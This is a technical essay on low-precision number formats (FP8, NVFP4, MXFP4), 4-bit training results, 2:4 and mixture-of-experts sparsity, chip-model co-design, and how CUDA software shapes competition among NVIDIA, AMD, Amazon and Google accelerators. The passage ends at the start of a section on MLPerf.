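Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a mantissa m. If the mantissa has M bits, then:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m ÷ 2^M)

The bias is a constant that makes negative exponents possible. When all the exponent bits are zero, the format drops the leading 1 and uses an exponent of 1 − bias, which lets it represent zero and a few very small numbers. FP4 has two exponent bits, one mantissa bit and a bias of 1. Its largest value has e = 3 and m = 1, which gives 2² × 1.5 = 6. FP4 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign.

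A floating-point number's exponent bits set its range, and its mantissa bits set its precision. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has fewer exponent bits and more mantissa bits, so its range is much narrower and its steps are an eighth the size. FP8 comes in two versions, each named after its number of exponent and mantissa bits. INT8 is an integer format, so its steps are all the same size.

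| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 | 576 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 | 121 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 | 64 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 16 |
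| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| INT8 | – | – | 127 | 1 | 64 |

### Why shorter numbers cost less

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. Every bit of one mantissa is multiplied by every bit of the other, so the circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. Counting the leading 1, an FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, so multiplying two of them takes 576 one-bit products, nine times as many as in BF16.

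Real chips gain less than this because they still have to add up the products in a long format and move the operands to the multipliers. The count falls fourfold from BF16 to FP8 (E4M3) and fourfold again from FP8 to FP4, but a B200's arithmetic rate only doubles at each step. Rubin's rate rises 4.4-fold at the first step and twofold at the second.

The saving in memory traffic is more dependable. The limit of 69 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3 70B on an H200 assumed 8-bit weights. At 16 bits, the limit falls to 34. It rises to 122 in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which shrinks the weights to about 39 gigabytes. Gupta and Mugazambi also point out that moving fewer bits saves energy, and that larger layers then fit in the TPU 8t's on-chip memory.

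### Mixed-precision training

Training adds up many tiny changes, so it is more sensitive to rounding than inference. The usual method multiplies short numbers but accumulates in long ones:

1. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a rounded 16-bit copy for each step.
2. The matrix engines multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in FP32.
3. Before the backward pass, the software multiplies the loss (the measure of the model's error) by a constant such as 1,024. This multiplies every gradient by the same amount.
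4. The software converts the gradients to FP32, divides them by the constant and updates the master copy. If a gradient has overflowed, it skips the update and lowers the constant.

Without the long accumulator, a sum of 4,096 ones in BF16 would stop at 256, because the next BF16 number is 258 and 257 rounds back down. The master copy prevents a similar rounding problem. If a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.001, a BF16 weight stays at 1, while an FP32 weight reaches 2 after 1,000 updates. Step 3, called loss scaling, is for FP16, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ would become zero, but multiplying it by 1,024 brings it into range. BF16 usually doesn't need this step.

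### A scale for each block

FP8 and FP4 cover too narrow a range for most tensors (matrices and other arrays of numbers), so the software first divides the numbers by a scale factor. A single scale for the whole tensor works badly when a few numbers, called outliers, are much larger than the rest. If the largest number is 600 and the scale maps it to 6, any positive number below 25 rounds to zero in FP4.

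Microscaling formats give each small block of numbers its own scale. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and a scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale. The FP8 scale can take values between powers of two but has less range, so NVFP4 adds an FP32 scale for the whole tensor. With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

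If the largest number in a block of 7.2, 3.6, −1.9 and 0.7 is 7.2, the ideal scale is 7.2 ÷ 6 = 1.2. MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and rounding up to 2 avoids cutting off the largest number. For NVFP4, if the largest number in the whole tensor is 21, the formula in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives a tensor scale of 21 ÷ (6 × 448) = 1/128. The block scale should then be 1.2 × 128 = 153.6. The nearest FP8 value is 160, so the combined scale is 160 ÷ 128 = 1.25.

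| Original | Divided by 2 | MXFP4 result | Error | Divided by 1.25 | NVFP4 result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 3.6 → 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 5.76 → 6 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.6 | 1.8 → 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.88 → 3 | 3.75 | 0.15 |
| −1.9 | −0.95 → −1 | −2 | 0.1 | −1.52 → −1.5 | −1.875 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 → 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.56 → 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.075 |

The average error is 0.4 in MXFP4 and 0.14 in NVFP4, but this block favours NVFP4. If its largest number were 12, both formats would use a scale of 2 and give the same results. NVFP4's smaller blocks help in either case, because an outlier reduces the precision of 15 neighbours instead of 31.

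### Training in 8 bits

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplication in FP8, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) had its own scaling factor, and so did each 128 by 128 block of weights. DeepSeek kept the master weights, attention, normalisation, the expert router and the first and last layers at higher precision.

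The comparison with BF16 comes from smaller models, which DeepSeek trained for about 1 trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 and 230 billion weights. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

Hopper's tensor cores made this harder because they keep only about 14 bits when they add up FP8 products. In a test with 4,096 products per result, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's programmers therefore moved the partial sums to the GPU's ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write such custom kernels if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. Blackwell's tensor cores now apply block scales themselves.

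### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's 2025 paper on NVFP4 was the first public test of 4-bit training over trillions of tokens. The company trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. Four techniques kept the 4-bit run stable:

- **Some layers in BF16.** These made up 16% of the layers that multiply by weights, most of them near the end of the network. With every such layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.
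- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These mix the numbers in a group by adding and subtracting them, which spreads out any outlier. In a group of two, for example, 8 and 0 become 5.7 and 5.7. Applying the same transform to both matrices leaves their product unchanged apart from rounding. NVIDIA used this only when computing weight gradients.
- **Square blocks of weights.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, so ordinary blocks would round the same weight differently in each pass. Blocks of 16 by 16 avoid this.
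- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** Normal rounding always turns 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five, which is right on average.

The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model's average coding score was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects the gap is partly noise. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-weight model, MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

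NVIDIA has since moved to much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights trained on 20 trillion. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AMD's approach by simulating it on older GPUs.

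| Experiment | Weights | Training tokens | Format | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, conventional model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |

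The smallest gap in the table is the weakest evidence because that run was so short. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Still, Wang and colleagues found a useful fix for master weights close to a rounding boundary, whose 4-bit versions can jump back and forth between two values. Setting each of these weights to the value it currently rounds to reduced the extra training steps from 20% to 5%.

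The figure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is an estimate too. NVIDIA copied the model at three points, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better than these copies.

### Instability and the layers left at 16 bits

Sceptics of 4-bit training can point to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which diverged twice during training. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to accumulating some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. It never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion, and ended training earlier than planned. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix the second divergence, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, although it could have done damage earlier.

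In *Nemotron 3 Super*, the share of weights with gradients of exactly zero reached 7% by the end of training, which NVIDIA attributes partly to very small values rounding to zero in NVFP4. The practical harm seems limited, because when NVIDIA continued training a late version of the model in 8 bits, the loss improved but task scores did not.

Most successful runs still keep some layers at higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues found that when every layer of an 8-billion-weight model was in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens even with their best method. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a small model, is an exception. It trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, including its first and last layers, then switched to BF16 to finish. Its design rescales the network's internal vectors, which may make rounding less harmful.

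The exempt layers can cancel most of FP4's speed advantage over FP8. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic runs in BF16 and the rest in FP4, Rubin would average about 16,200 trillion operations per second at NVIDIA's peak rates, less than half its 4-bit rate. FP8 training also keeps a few layers in BF16, three blocks of 62 in NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight comparison. With that share, FP8 training on Rubin would average about 15,000 trillion operations per second, so the 4-bit method would be only 8% faster. Running the 4-bit method's exempt layers in FP8 instead would raise its average to about 30,400 trillion. NVIDIA allows for this in its 2025 paper but has mostly kept those layers in BF16 in its large runs.

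### A scaling law for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the cost of short numbers from 465 training runs, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that lower precision acts like a smaller model:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

N is the actual number of weights. The three P values are the bits used for weights, activations and the KV cache, and each γ is a constant fitted to the results. If every γ were 3, an illustrative value, an 8-bit model would perform like one with 81% as many weights and a 4-bit model like one with 40%. The 4-bit model would need twice as many weights to match the 8-bit one, which would cancel a doubling of arithmetic speed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that both the 16-bit standard and the push below 4 bits may be wasteful.

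The form of the law has lasted, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a version of it for weights with very few bits. The constants are less certain because Kumar and colleagues mostly trained models of 30 to 220 million weights, checked their predictions only up to 1.7 billion, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. They also mainly used integer formats, so techniques such as those in NVIDIA's runs could change the constants considerably.

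They also found that post-training quantisation, in which developers train a model at 16 bits and then shorten its numbers, adds more loss as the ratio of training tokens to weights grows. The added loss rises exponentially as the bits decrease. Past some point, more training makes the shortened model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites similar results from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that fully trained models degraded more than undertrained ones. This matters because developers often train small models on far more data than the original scaling laws recommend, to make them cheaper to serve.

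### Long reasoning with short weights

Small errors could also build up when a model reasons over thousands of tokens. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models with 4-bit and 3-bit integer weights, many of which still gave correct answers but took longer to reach them. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B made with the GPTQ method kept its average accuracy on reasoning tasks and wrote 3.7% more reasoning tokens. Simple rounding to 4 bits also preserved accuracy, but the model wrote 43% more. At 3 bits, two methods made the smaller Qwen3-4B write almost four times as much.

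The extra text a quantized model writes can use up the time saved on each token. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit kernel generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), however, reports that good 4-bit methods largely preserved accuracy and kept reasoning about the same length. Accuracy loss and longer reasoning were bigger problems with harsher rounding, especially in small models.

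NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has the best evidence on whether 4-bit numbers are enough for long tasks. On BrowseComp, where the model searches the web, the 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions both scored 39.5% and used about 140,000 tokens per attempt. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the 4-bit version scored 2.4 points lower but used 9% fewer tokens. On GDPval, which tests professional work, it scored 1.9 points higher, so differences of this size may be noise.

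Developers can also train a model to cope with the rounding, a method called quantisation-aware training. Lian and colleagues found this more promising than changing the prompts or how the model picks tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its use after pre-training. DeepSeek rounded the experts' weights to MXFP4, then converted them to FP8 for the arithmetic. The conversion loses no further precision because FP8 can represent every scaled FP4 value that occurs in the model. Using MXFP4 saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, since current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8.

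### What chip designers are betting on

Amazon's Trainium3 suits that kind of use, because 4-bit numbers reduce its memory traffic but, by AWS's figures, do not speed up its arithmetic. NVIDIA's Rubin and Google's TPU 8t both do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit rate. This will help in prefill and training, where arithmetic is the limit, if models can tolerate 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights. The doubling does not raise a chip's score under US export rules, which weight the rate by bit length.

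So far, measured training speedups have been much smaller than the increase in peak rate. *Dory1.0-4B* trained about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16, although Blackwell's peak rate is at least four times as high in NVFP4. Speeding up only 22% of the work fourfold would give the same gain. Larger models should benefit more, because they spend a larger share of their training time on large matrix multiplications.

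Making up for a slightly worse loss also takes more training tokens. In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a 0.4% gap would take about 13% more tokens, which would cancel more than half of a 20% speedup but little of a twofold one. This estimate is rough because each additional token reduces the loss less in longer runs.

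A fair test would train two copies of a large model from start to finish, one mostly in 4 bits and one in 8, with the same budget of money or energy instead of the same number of tokens. It would compare them after post-training, on long reasoning and agent tasks, and count the tokens each one needs. If the 4-bit model does clearly better, Trainium3 lacks a useful training feature that its rivals have. If the two do equally well, the faster 4-bit arithmetic in Rubin and the TPU 8t will be useful mainly for processing prompts.

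## Should chips be shaped to today's models?

Fast 4-bit arithmetic justifies the chip area it takes up only if models tolerate 4-bit numbers. Designers take a similar risk when they fit a chip to the structure of current models. The gains can be very large, but a model that can't use Rubin's tensor cores would run at about 3% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to avoid such models, even ones that might turn out to be better.

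### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but CPUs were too slow to train networks with many layers, and the field largely ignored such networks for decades. Then researchers tried GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

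Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, for example, a design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker put the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million and the development time at two to three years, and a chip is viable only if its use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for models that already have commercial uses.

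Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that algorithms also shape hardware, because researchers can create a market for new hardware by writing algorithms for it before it exists. Some chip designers now plan with the people who build models. Google, for instance, designed its eighth-generation TPUs with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. But a laboratory that already trains transformers will mostly ask for better transformer chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that joint design could lock in transformers and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token.

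Sparsity is a good test of Hooker's argument, because chipmakers built hardware for one kind and model developers mostly adopted another.

### Two zeros in every four

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero. Deleting them saves work only if the chip can skip the resulting zeros, which a matrix engine can't easily do when the zeros can be anywhere. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) notes that deleting even 95% of the weights often produced no speedup. It describes NVIDIA's solution, 2:4 sparsity, which first appeared in Ampere and allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four consecutive weights.

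Suppose a group of weights is 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −1.1. The software deletes the two closest to zero and stores 0.9 and −1.1, each with a two-bit index for its position. If the four inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the tensor core uses the indices to pick out 2 and 3. It then computes 0.9 × 2 − 1.1 × 3 = −1.5 with two multiplications instead of four. The original weights would have given −1.8.

The A100's peak 16-bit rate doubles from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second because the tensor core covers twice as many inputs per cycle. Memory use falls by less than half, from 64 bits per group to 36, because the indices also take up space.

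To recover the lost accuracy, Mishra and colleagues repeated the training with the deleted weights fixed at zero. This worked well on the models of the time. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.2% compared with 76.1% before, and BERT-Large kept its score of 91.9 on a question-answering test. Some small networks lost a point or more unless the software first rearranged the weights. Training twice was acceptable for these models, but it is much harder to justify for one trained on 15 trillion tokens.

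Language models have suffered more. *SlideSparse* reports that 2:4 pruning cut the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 54% to 15%. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 school mathematics problems:

| Version of the model | Solved in FP8 | Solved in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 55% | 46% |
| Half the weights deleted | 3% | 2% |
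| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 31% | 13% |
| Retrained on 13 billion tokens | 63% | – |

The 63% came from a model that other developers had retrained on different data. Its lead over the original may be noise, because the test had so few problems. The NVFP4 results are worse partly because Blackwell's 4-bit hardware needs the zeros in adjacent pairs, which forces the software to delete more of the large weights.

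Qin's main finding is that developers should reduce the precision of a model's weights before pruning any. If the weights follow a normal distribution, 2:4 pruning causes an error of about 36%, regardless of the precision of the remaining weights. Rounding every weight to 8 bits causes an error of 0.6%, and rounding to 4 bits about 12%. On all three GPUs that Qin tested, ordinary FP8 multiplication was also faster than 2:4 multiplication with 16-bit weights. Pruning was useful only once the model was already in the shortest format the hardware supported. On an H100, the pruned and well-retrained model in FP8 processed prompts 27% faster than the unpruned FP8 model.

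Few developers have used the feature. Red Hat (2024) described new sparse FP8 kernels for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Qin reports that vLLM removed its 2:4 support in 2026 because so few users relied on it. NVIDIA still builds the circuits into its GPUs, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA as supporting the pattern too. *SpenseGPT* also reports that sparse multiplication on a B200 could be slower than dense multiplication when the batch was small. Hardware support alone was therefore not enough for 2:4 sparsity to succeed, which counts against a strong version of Hooker's argument.

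### Rubin's two 4-bit rates

NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s (50,000 trillion operations per second) for 4-bit inference but 35 for training because the inference figure is the sparse rate.

On Rubin, NVIDIA suggests applying the 2:4 pattern to attention scores, so developers don't have to prune the weights. The tensor cores compute all the scores. The chip then compresses each group of four scores to two as it reads them from tensor memory, and softmax and the multiplication by the values use only those two. Multiplying by the values normally takes as many multiply-adds as computing the scores, so halving that work saves a quarter of attention's multiply-adds. It also halves the number of exponentials in softmax.

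There is some evidence that models can tolerate this. When Qin kept only the two largest scores in each group in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose only from 7.23 to 7.29. But on older GPUs, software had to select and compress the scores, which took so long that the multiplication ran at about half its dense speed. Rubin's compression hardware is meant to reduce that time.

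Training is harder to speed up this way. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, so the zeros would have to fit the pattern along both rows and columns. They might also have to move as the weights change. The 35 petaFLOP/s figure therefore applies to training and to inference on any model that doesn't use sparsity. Even for sparse work, the advertised gain is 43%, compared with the doubling NVIDIA claimed for the A100.

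### Sparsity by routing

Mixture-of-experts models skip far more work than 2:4 sparsity does. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

Mixture-of-experts sparsity spread because it suits existing chips. Each expert consists of ordinary dense matrices, so a matrix engine can multiply them without indices or special circuits. The model also learns which experts to use during normal training, so developers don't have to prune a finished model and then retrain it to recover accuracy. Unlike pruned weights, which are permanently removed, the weights that one token skips remain available for other tokens.

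The saving in memory is much smaller. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, or three Rubin GPUs, although one token uses only 37 gigabytes of it. Different tokens also need different experts, so the chips soon have to read nearly all of them. If each token picked eight of the 256 experts at random, the average for one layer would be:

| Tokens in the batch | Experts the chips must read | Share of all experts |
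|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% |
| 8 | 57 | 22% |
| 32 | 163 | 64% |
| 128 | 252 | 98% |

Uneven load adds to the waiting. Even if tokens were assigned to experts at random, with an average of 32 per expert, the busiest of the 256 experts would receive nearly 50.

Routing also creates all-to-all traffic, in which every chip may have to send data to every other. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* works out the cost for chips that each handle 32 tokens. A token goes to eight chosen experts and one that all tokens share. It is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, this takes:

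3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion = 121 microseconds

The software splits the work into two halves so that one can communicate while the other calculates. Each layer then needs at least 242 microseconds, so 61 layers need at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. Over the 900-gigabyte links inside a Blackwell rack, the limit would be about 1,200, which the paper calls purely theoretical. Faster links therefore help these models far more than faster multiplication would.

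Rubin includes a smaller change for the same models. The weight matrices of different experts usually have the same shape but sit at different addresses. On earlier GPUs, a program had to edit an in-memory description of a matrix before copying the matrix. On Rubin, it can put the matrix's address in the copy instruction.

Attention can be sparse in a similarly coarse way. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from 2025, uses a small scoring step to select at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the main attention step then reads only 1.6% of the cache.

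### SparseCore

Google's SparseCore handles another kind of sparse work, embedding lookups. A recommendation model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each product or user. If a table has a million entries of 128 numbers each, looking one up means reading 128 numbers. Using a matrix multiplication instead would take 128 million multiply-adds, nearly all of them by zero. Lookups are still difficult because a request may need many entries scattered across memory. SparseCore is a separate unit that fetches them while the matrix units do other work.

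The SparseCore can also manage transfers between chips when what has to move depends on the data. Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as central to the TPU 8t, which Google intends for models with large embedding tables as well as for pre-training. On the TPU 8i, Google replaced Ironwood's four SparseCores with the unit that adds up partial results. That suits language models, which look up only one embedding per token, but it probably makes the 8i worse for serving recommendation models. Google can accept this because it has other chips for that work.

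### Models shaped to chips

Developers also change models to fit the hardware. In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) found that choosing layer sizes to suit the chip could raise throughput by up to 39% with a similar number of weights. An A100's tensor cores work best when the dimensions of 16-bit matrices are multiples of 64. The 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 represents each token with 2,560 numbers and divides them among 32 attention heads, so each head gets 80. With 20 heads, each would get 128, a multiple of 64, and the model would run 1.18 times as fast.

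The number of tiles matters too. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, so 109 equal tiles take two rounds, and the second round leaves 107 multiprocessors idle. Small changes to a model's dimensions can make it noticeably faster. Anthony and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who sped up a small model by 25% by increasing its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 50,304, a multiple of 64.

Developers copied GPT-3's head size into at least four other families of models, mainly because using the same dimensions made comparisons easier. Habit can therefore preserve a design even when it runs inefficiently on the hardware. A model can also be fitted too closely to one machine. The Summit supercomputer had six GPUs in each server, and a model with dimensions divisible by six may run poorly on the more common servers with eight.

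DeepSeek went further and adapted the structure of V3 to its hardware, a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Besides training in FP8, DeepSeek made two large changes:

- **A compressed cache.** The model stores one short list per token from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a context of 128,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 66 gigabytes to 9.
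- **Restricted routing.** Links within a server were about four times as fast as the network between servers. DeepSeek divided the experts among eight servers and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and the GPUs there pass it on, so the worst case falls from eight crossings to four.

Even so, up to 20 multiprocessors on each GPU had to handle communication during training, about 15% of the 132 on an H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends that chipmakers add a separate processor for this work and build tensor cores that add up FP8 products more precisely. Amazon's Trainium3 now has small cores for communication, and the TPU 8i has a separate unit for combining results.

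These examples support the reply to Hooker, since model developers do adapt to chips and publish what they want from the next ones. But the changes DeepSeek requests would mostly speed up the kind of model it already trains, which is the risk *Beyond Moore's Law* describes. Still, better links and more precise sums would help many other models, whereas the 2:4 circuits help only those that fit one pattern.

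*Exstill* (2026) proposes designing the model and the chip together instead of fitting one to the other. Taalas builds a model's weights into the silicon, but the *Exstill* chip would load new weights for each task, so one chip design could serve many tasks. The model's structure would still be hard to change after the chip is manufactured.

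## How far does software tie buyers to one chip?

Even a model whose dimensions suit a chip runs slowly until somebody writes good programs for the chip. NVIDIA has been developing such software the longest. Its platform, CUDA, dates from 2007 and includes an extension of the C++ language, a compiler, tools for finding bottlenecks, and libraries for matrix multiplication (cuBLAS), neural networks (cuDNN) and communication between GPUs (NCCL). Many programmers learned on CUDA, and researchers usually release new methods for it first. A rival chip with better specifications can still lose to NVIDIA's because its buyer has to make up for years of missing software.

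The opposing view is that software ties buyers only weakly to one chip, because few of them program in CUDA directly. Most write their models in PyTorch and serve them with vLLM or SGLang, two open-source engines. If a chipmaker gets those programs to run well, its customers can switch without rewriting much. Compilers can generate many of the remaining kernels, and AI systems have begun to write others.

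### One attention layer by three routes

In PyTorch, the core of an attention layer is three lines of code: a matrix multiplication, a softmax and a second matrix multiplication. There are three ways to turn those lines into machine instructions.

One way to run attention on an NVIDIA GPU is with hand-written CUDA kernels. In PyTorch, attention can be written as three lines, with a softmax between two matrix multiplications. PyTorch normally runs each line as soon as it reaches it, so it calls cuBLAS for the multiplications and its own kernel for softmax, and the scores travel to HBM and back between steps. A developer can instead replace all three lines with one call to a fused kernel such as FlashAttention. Its hand-written code specifies which warps load data, which ones calculate and where each tile sits on the chip. NVIDIA's compiler translates that code into PTX, an intermediate instruction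 set, and then into the machine instructions of a particular GPU. PTX lets old programs run on new GPUs but doesn't keep them fast, so FlashAttention needed a new design for Hopper and another for Blackwell.

XLA, Google's compiler, starts from a graph of every operation in the model, which the framework records and passes to it in a standard format called StableHLO. XLA fuses neighbouring operations, chooses tile sizes, plans the copies into on-chip memory and overlaps communication with arithmetic. It doesn't normally derive FlashAttention's method of rescaling running sums, so programmers write that kernel in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels, and insert it into the graph. XLA compiles for fixed shapes, so a new text length or batch size can trigger another compilation. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) names this recompilation as a main focus of Google's compiler team.

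Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lies between the two. The programmer writes a function that takes one tile of queries, loops over tiles of keys and values, and updates the running sums. The compiler assigns the numbers to threads, picks the tensor-core instructions and schedules the copies, then produces PTX for NVIDIA's GPUs or machine code for AMD's. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code for many operations. The programmer gives up some control over these choices, and Triton's developers have to add support for each new hardware feature, such as Blackwell's tensor memory, before Triton programs can use it fully.

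### What AMD, Amazon and Google offer

| Chips | Software platform | Languages for kernels | Main route from PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | CUDA | CUDA C++, Triton | Direct |
| AMD GPUs | ROCm | HIP, Triton | Direct |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | NKI | XLA graphs, then Amazon's compiler |
| Google TPUs | XLA | Pallas | PyTorch/XLA, with TorchTPU to replace it |

AMD's software stays closest to CUDA. HIP, the programming language of its ROCm platform, copies CUDA almost function for function, so a tool can translate much of a CUDA program by changing names. For example, cudaMalloc, which reserves GPU memory, becomes hipMalloc. PyTorch even uses the device name "cuda" for AMD GPUs. The translated program will usually run, but a kernel tuned for NVIDIA's tensor cores won't be fast on AMD's matrix units, which have different instructions.

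Amazon's Neuron software compiles whole graphs, as XLA does, and lets programmers use NKI to write their own kernels, which operate on tiles of data. For years, PyTorch users reached both Trainium and TPUs through PyTorch/XLA, a package the PyTorch project describes as a bridge to several kinds of hardware. It worked poorly on TPUs, and Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, told The Stack that access through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

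One problem was that PyTorch/XLA was designed for every chip to run exactly the same program. In real training code the programs often differ, for example because the first process writes the logs. TorchTPU, the replacement, allows such differences and lets developers run operations one at a time while they look for errors. A faster mode groups operations automatically, and Basile and colleagues say it is 50% to more than 100% faster than running them one at a time. In principle, a developer can move a model to TPUs by changing only the device name to "tpu". But many models have attention heads of 64 numbers, and TPUs work best with 128 or 256, so the fastest version may be a slightly different model.

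### Delivered speed in 2024

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published a comparison of AMD's MI300X with NVIDIA's H100 that became the standard example of CUDA's advantage. It measured large matrix multiplications, the operation on which a chip should come closest to its peak. The rates are in trillions of operations per second:

| | H100, peak | H100, measured | MI300X, peak | MI300X, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
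| 16-bit | 989 | 720 (73%) | 1,307 | 620 (47%) |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1,280 (65%) | 2,600 | 990 (38%) |

The MI300X was rated 32% faster at 16 bits, but it ran 14% slower in the test, even with special versions of the software supplied by AMD's engineers. Software may not account for the whole shortfall, since a chip may also lower its clock speed under heavy load to stay within its power limit.

### MLPerf

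MLPerf, the industry benchmark, fixes the model and the quality a system must reach. Companies choose how many chips to use, the software and, within limits, the number format. They also choose which tests to enter, so a missing result can be informative.

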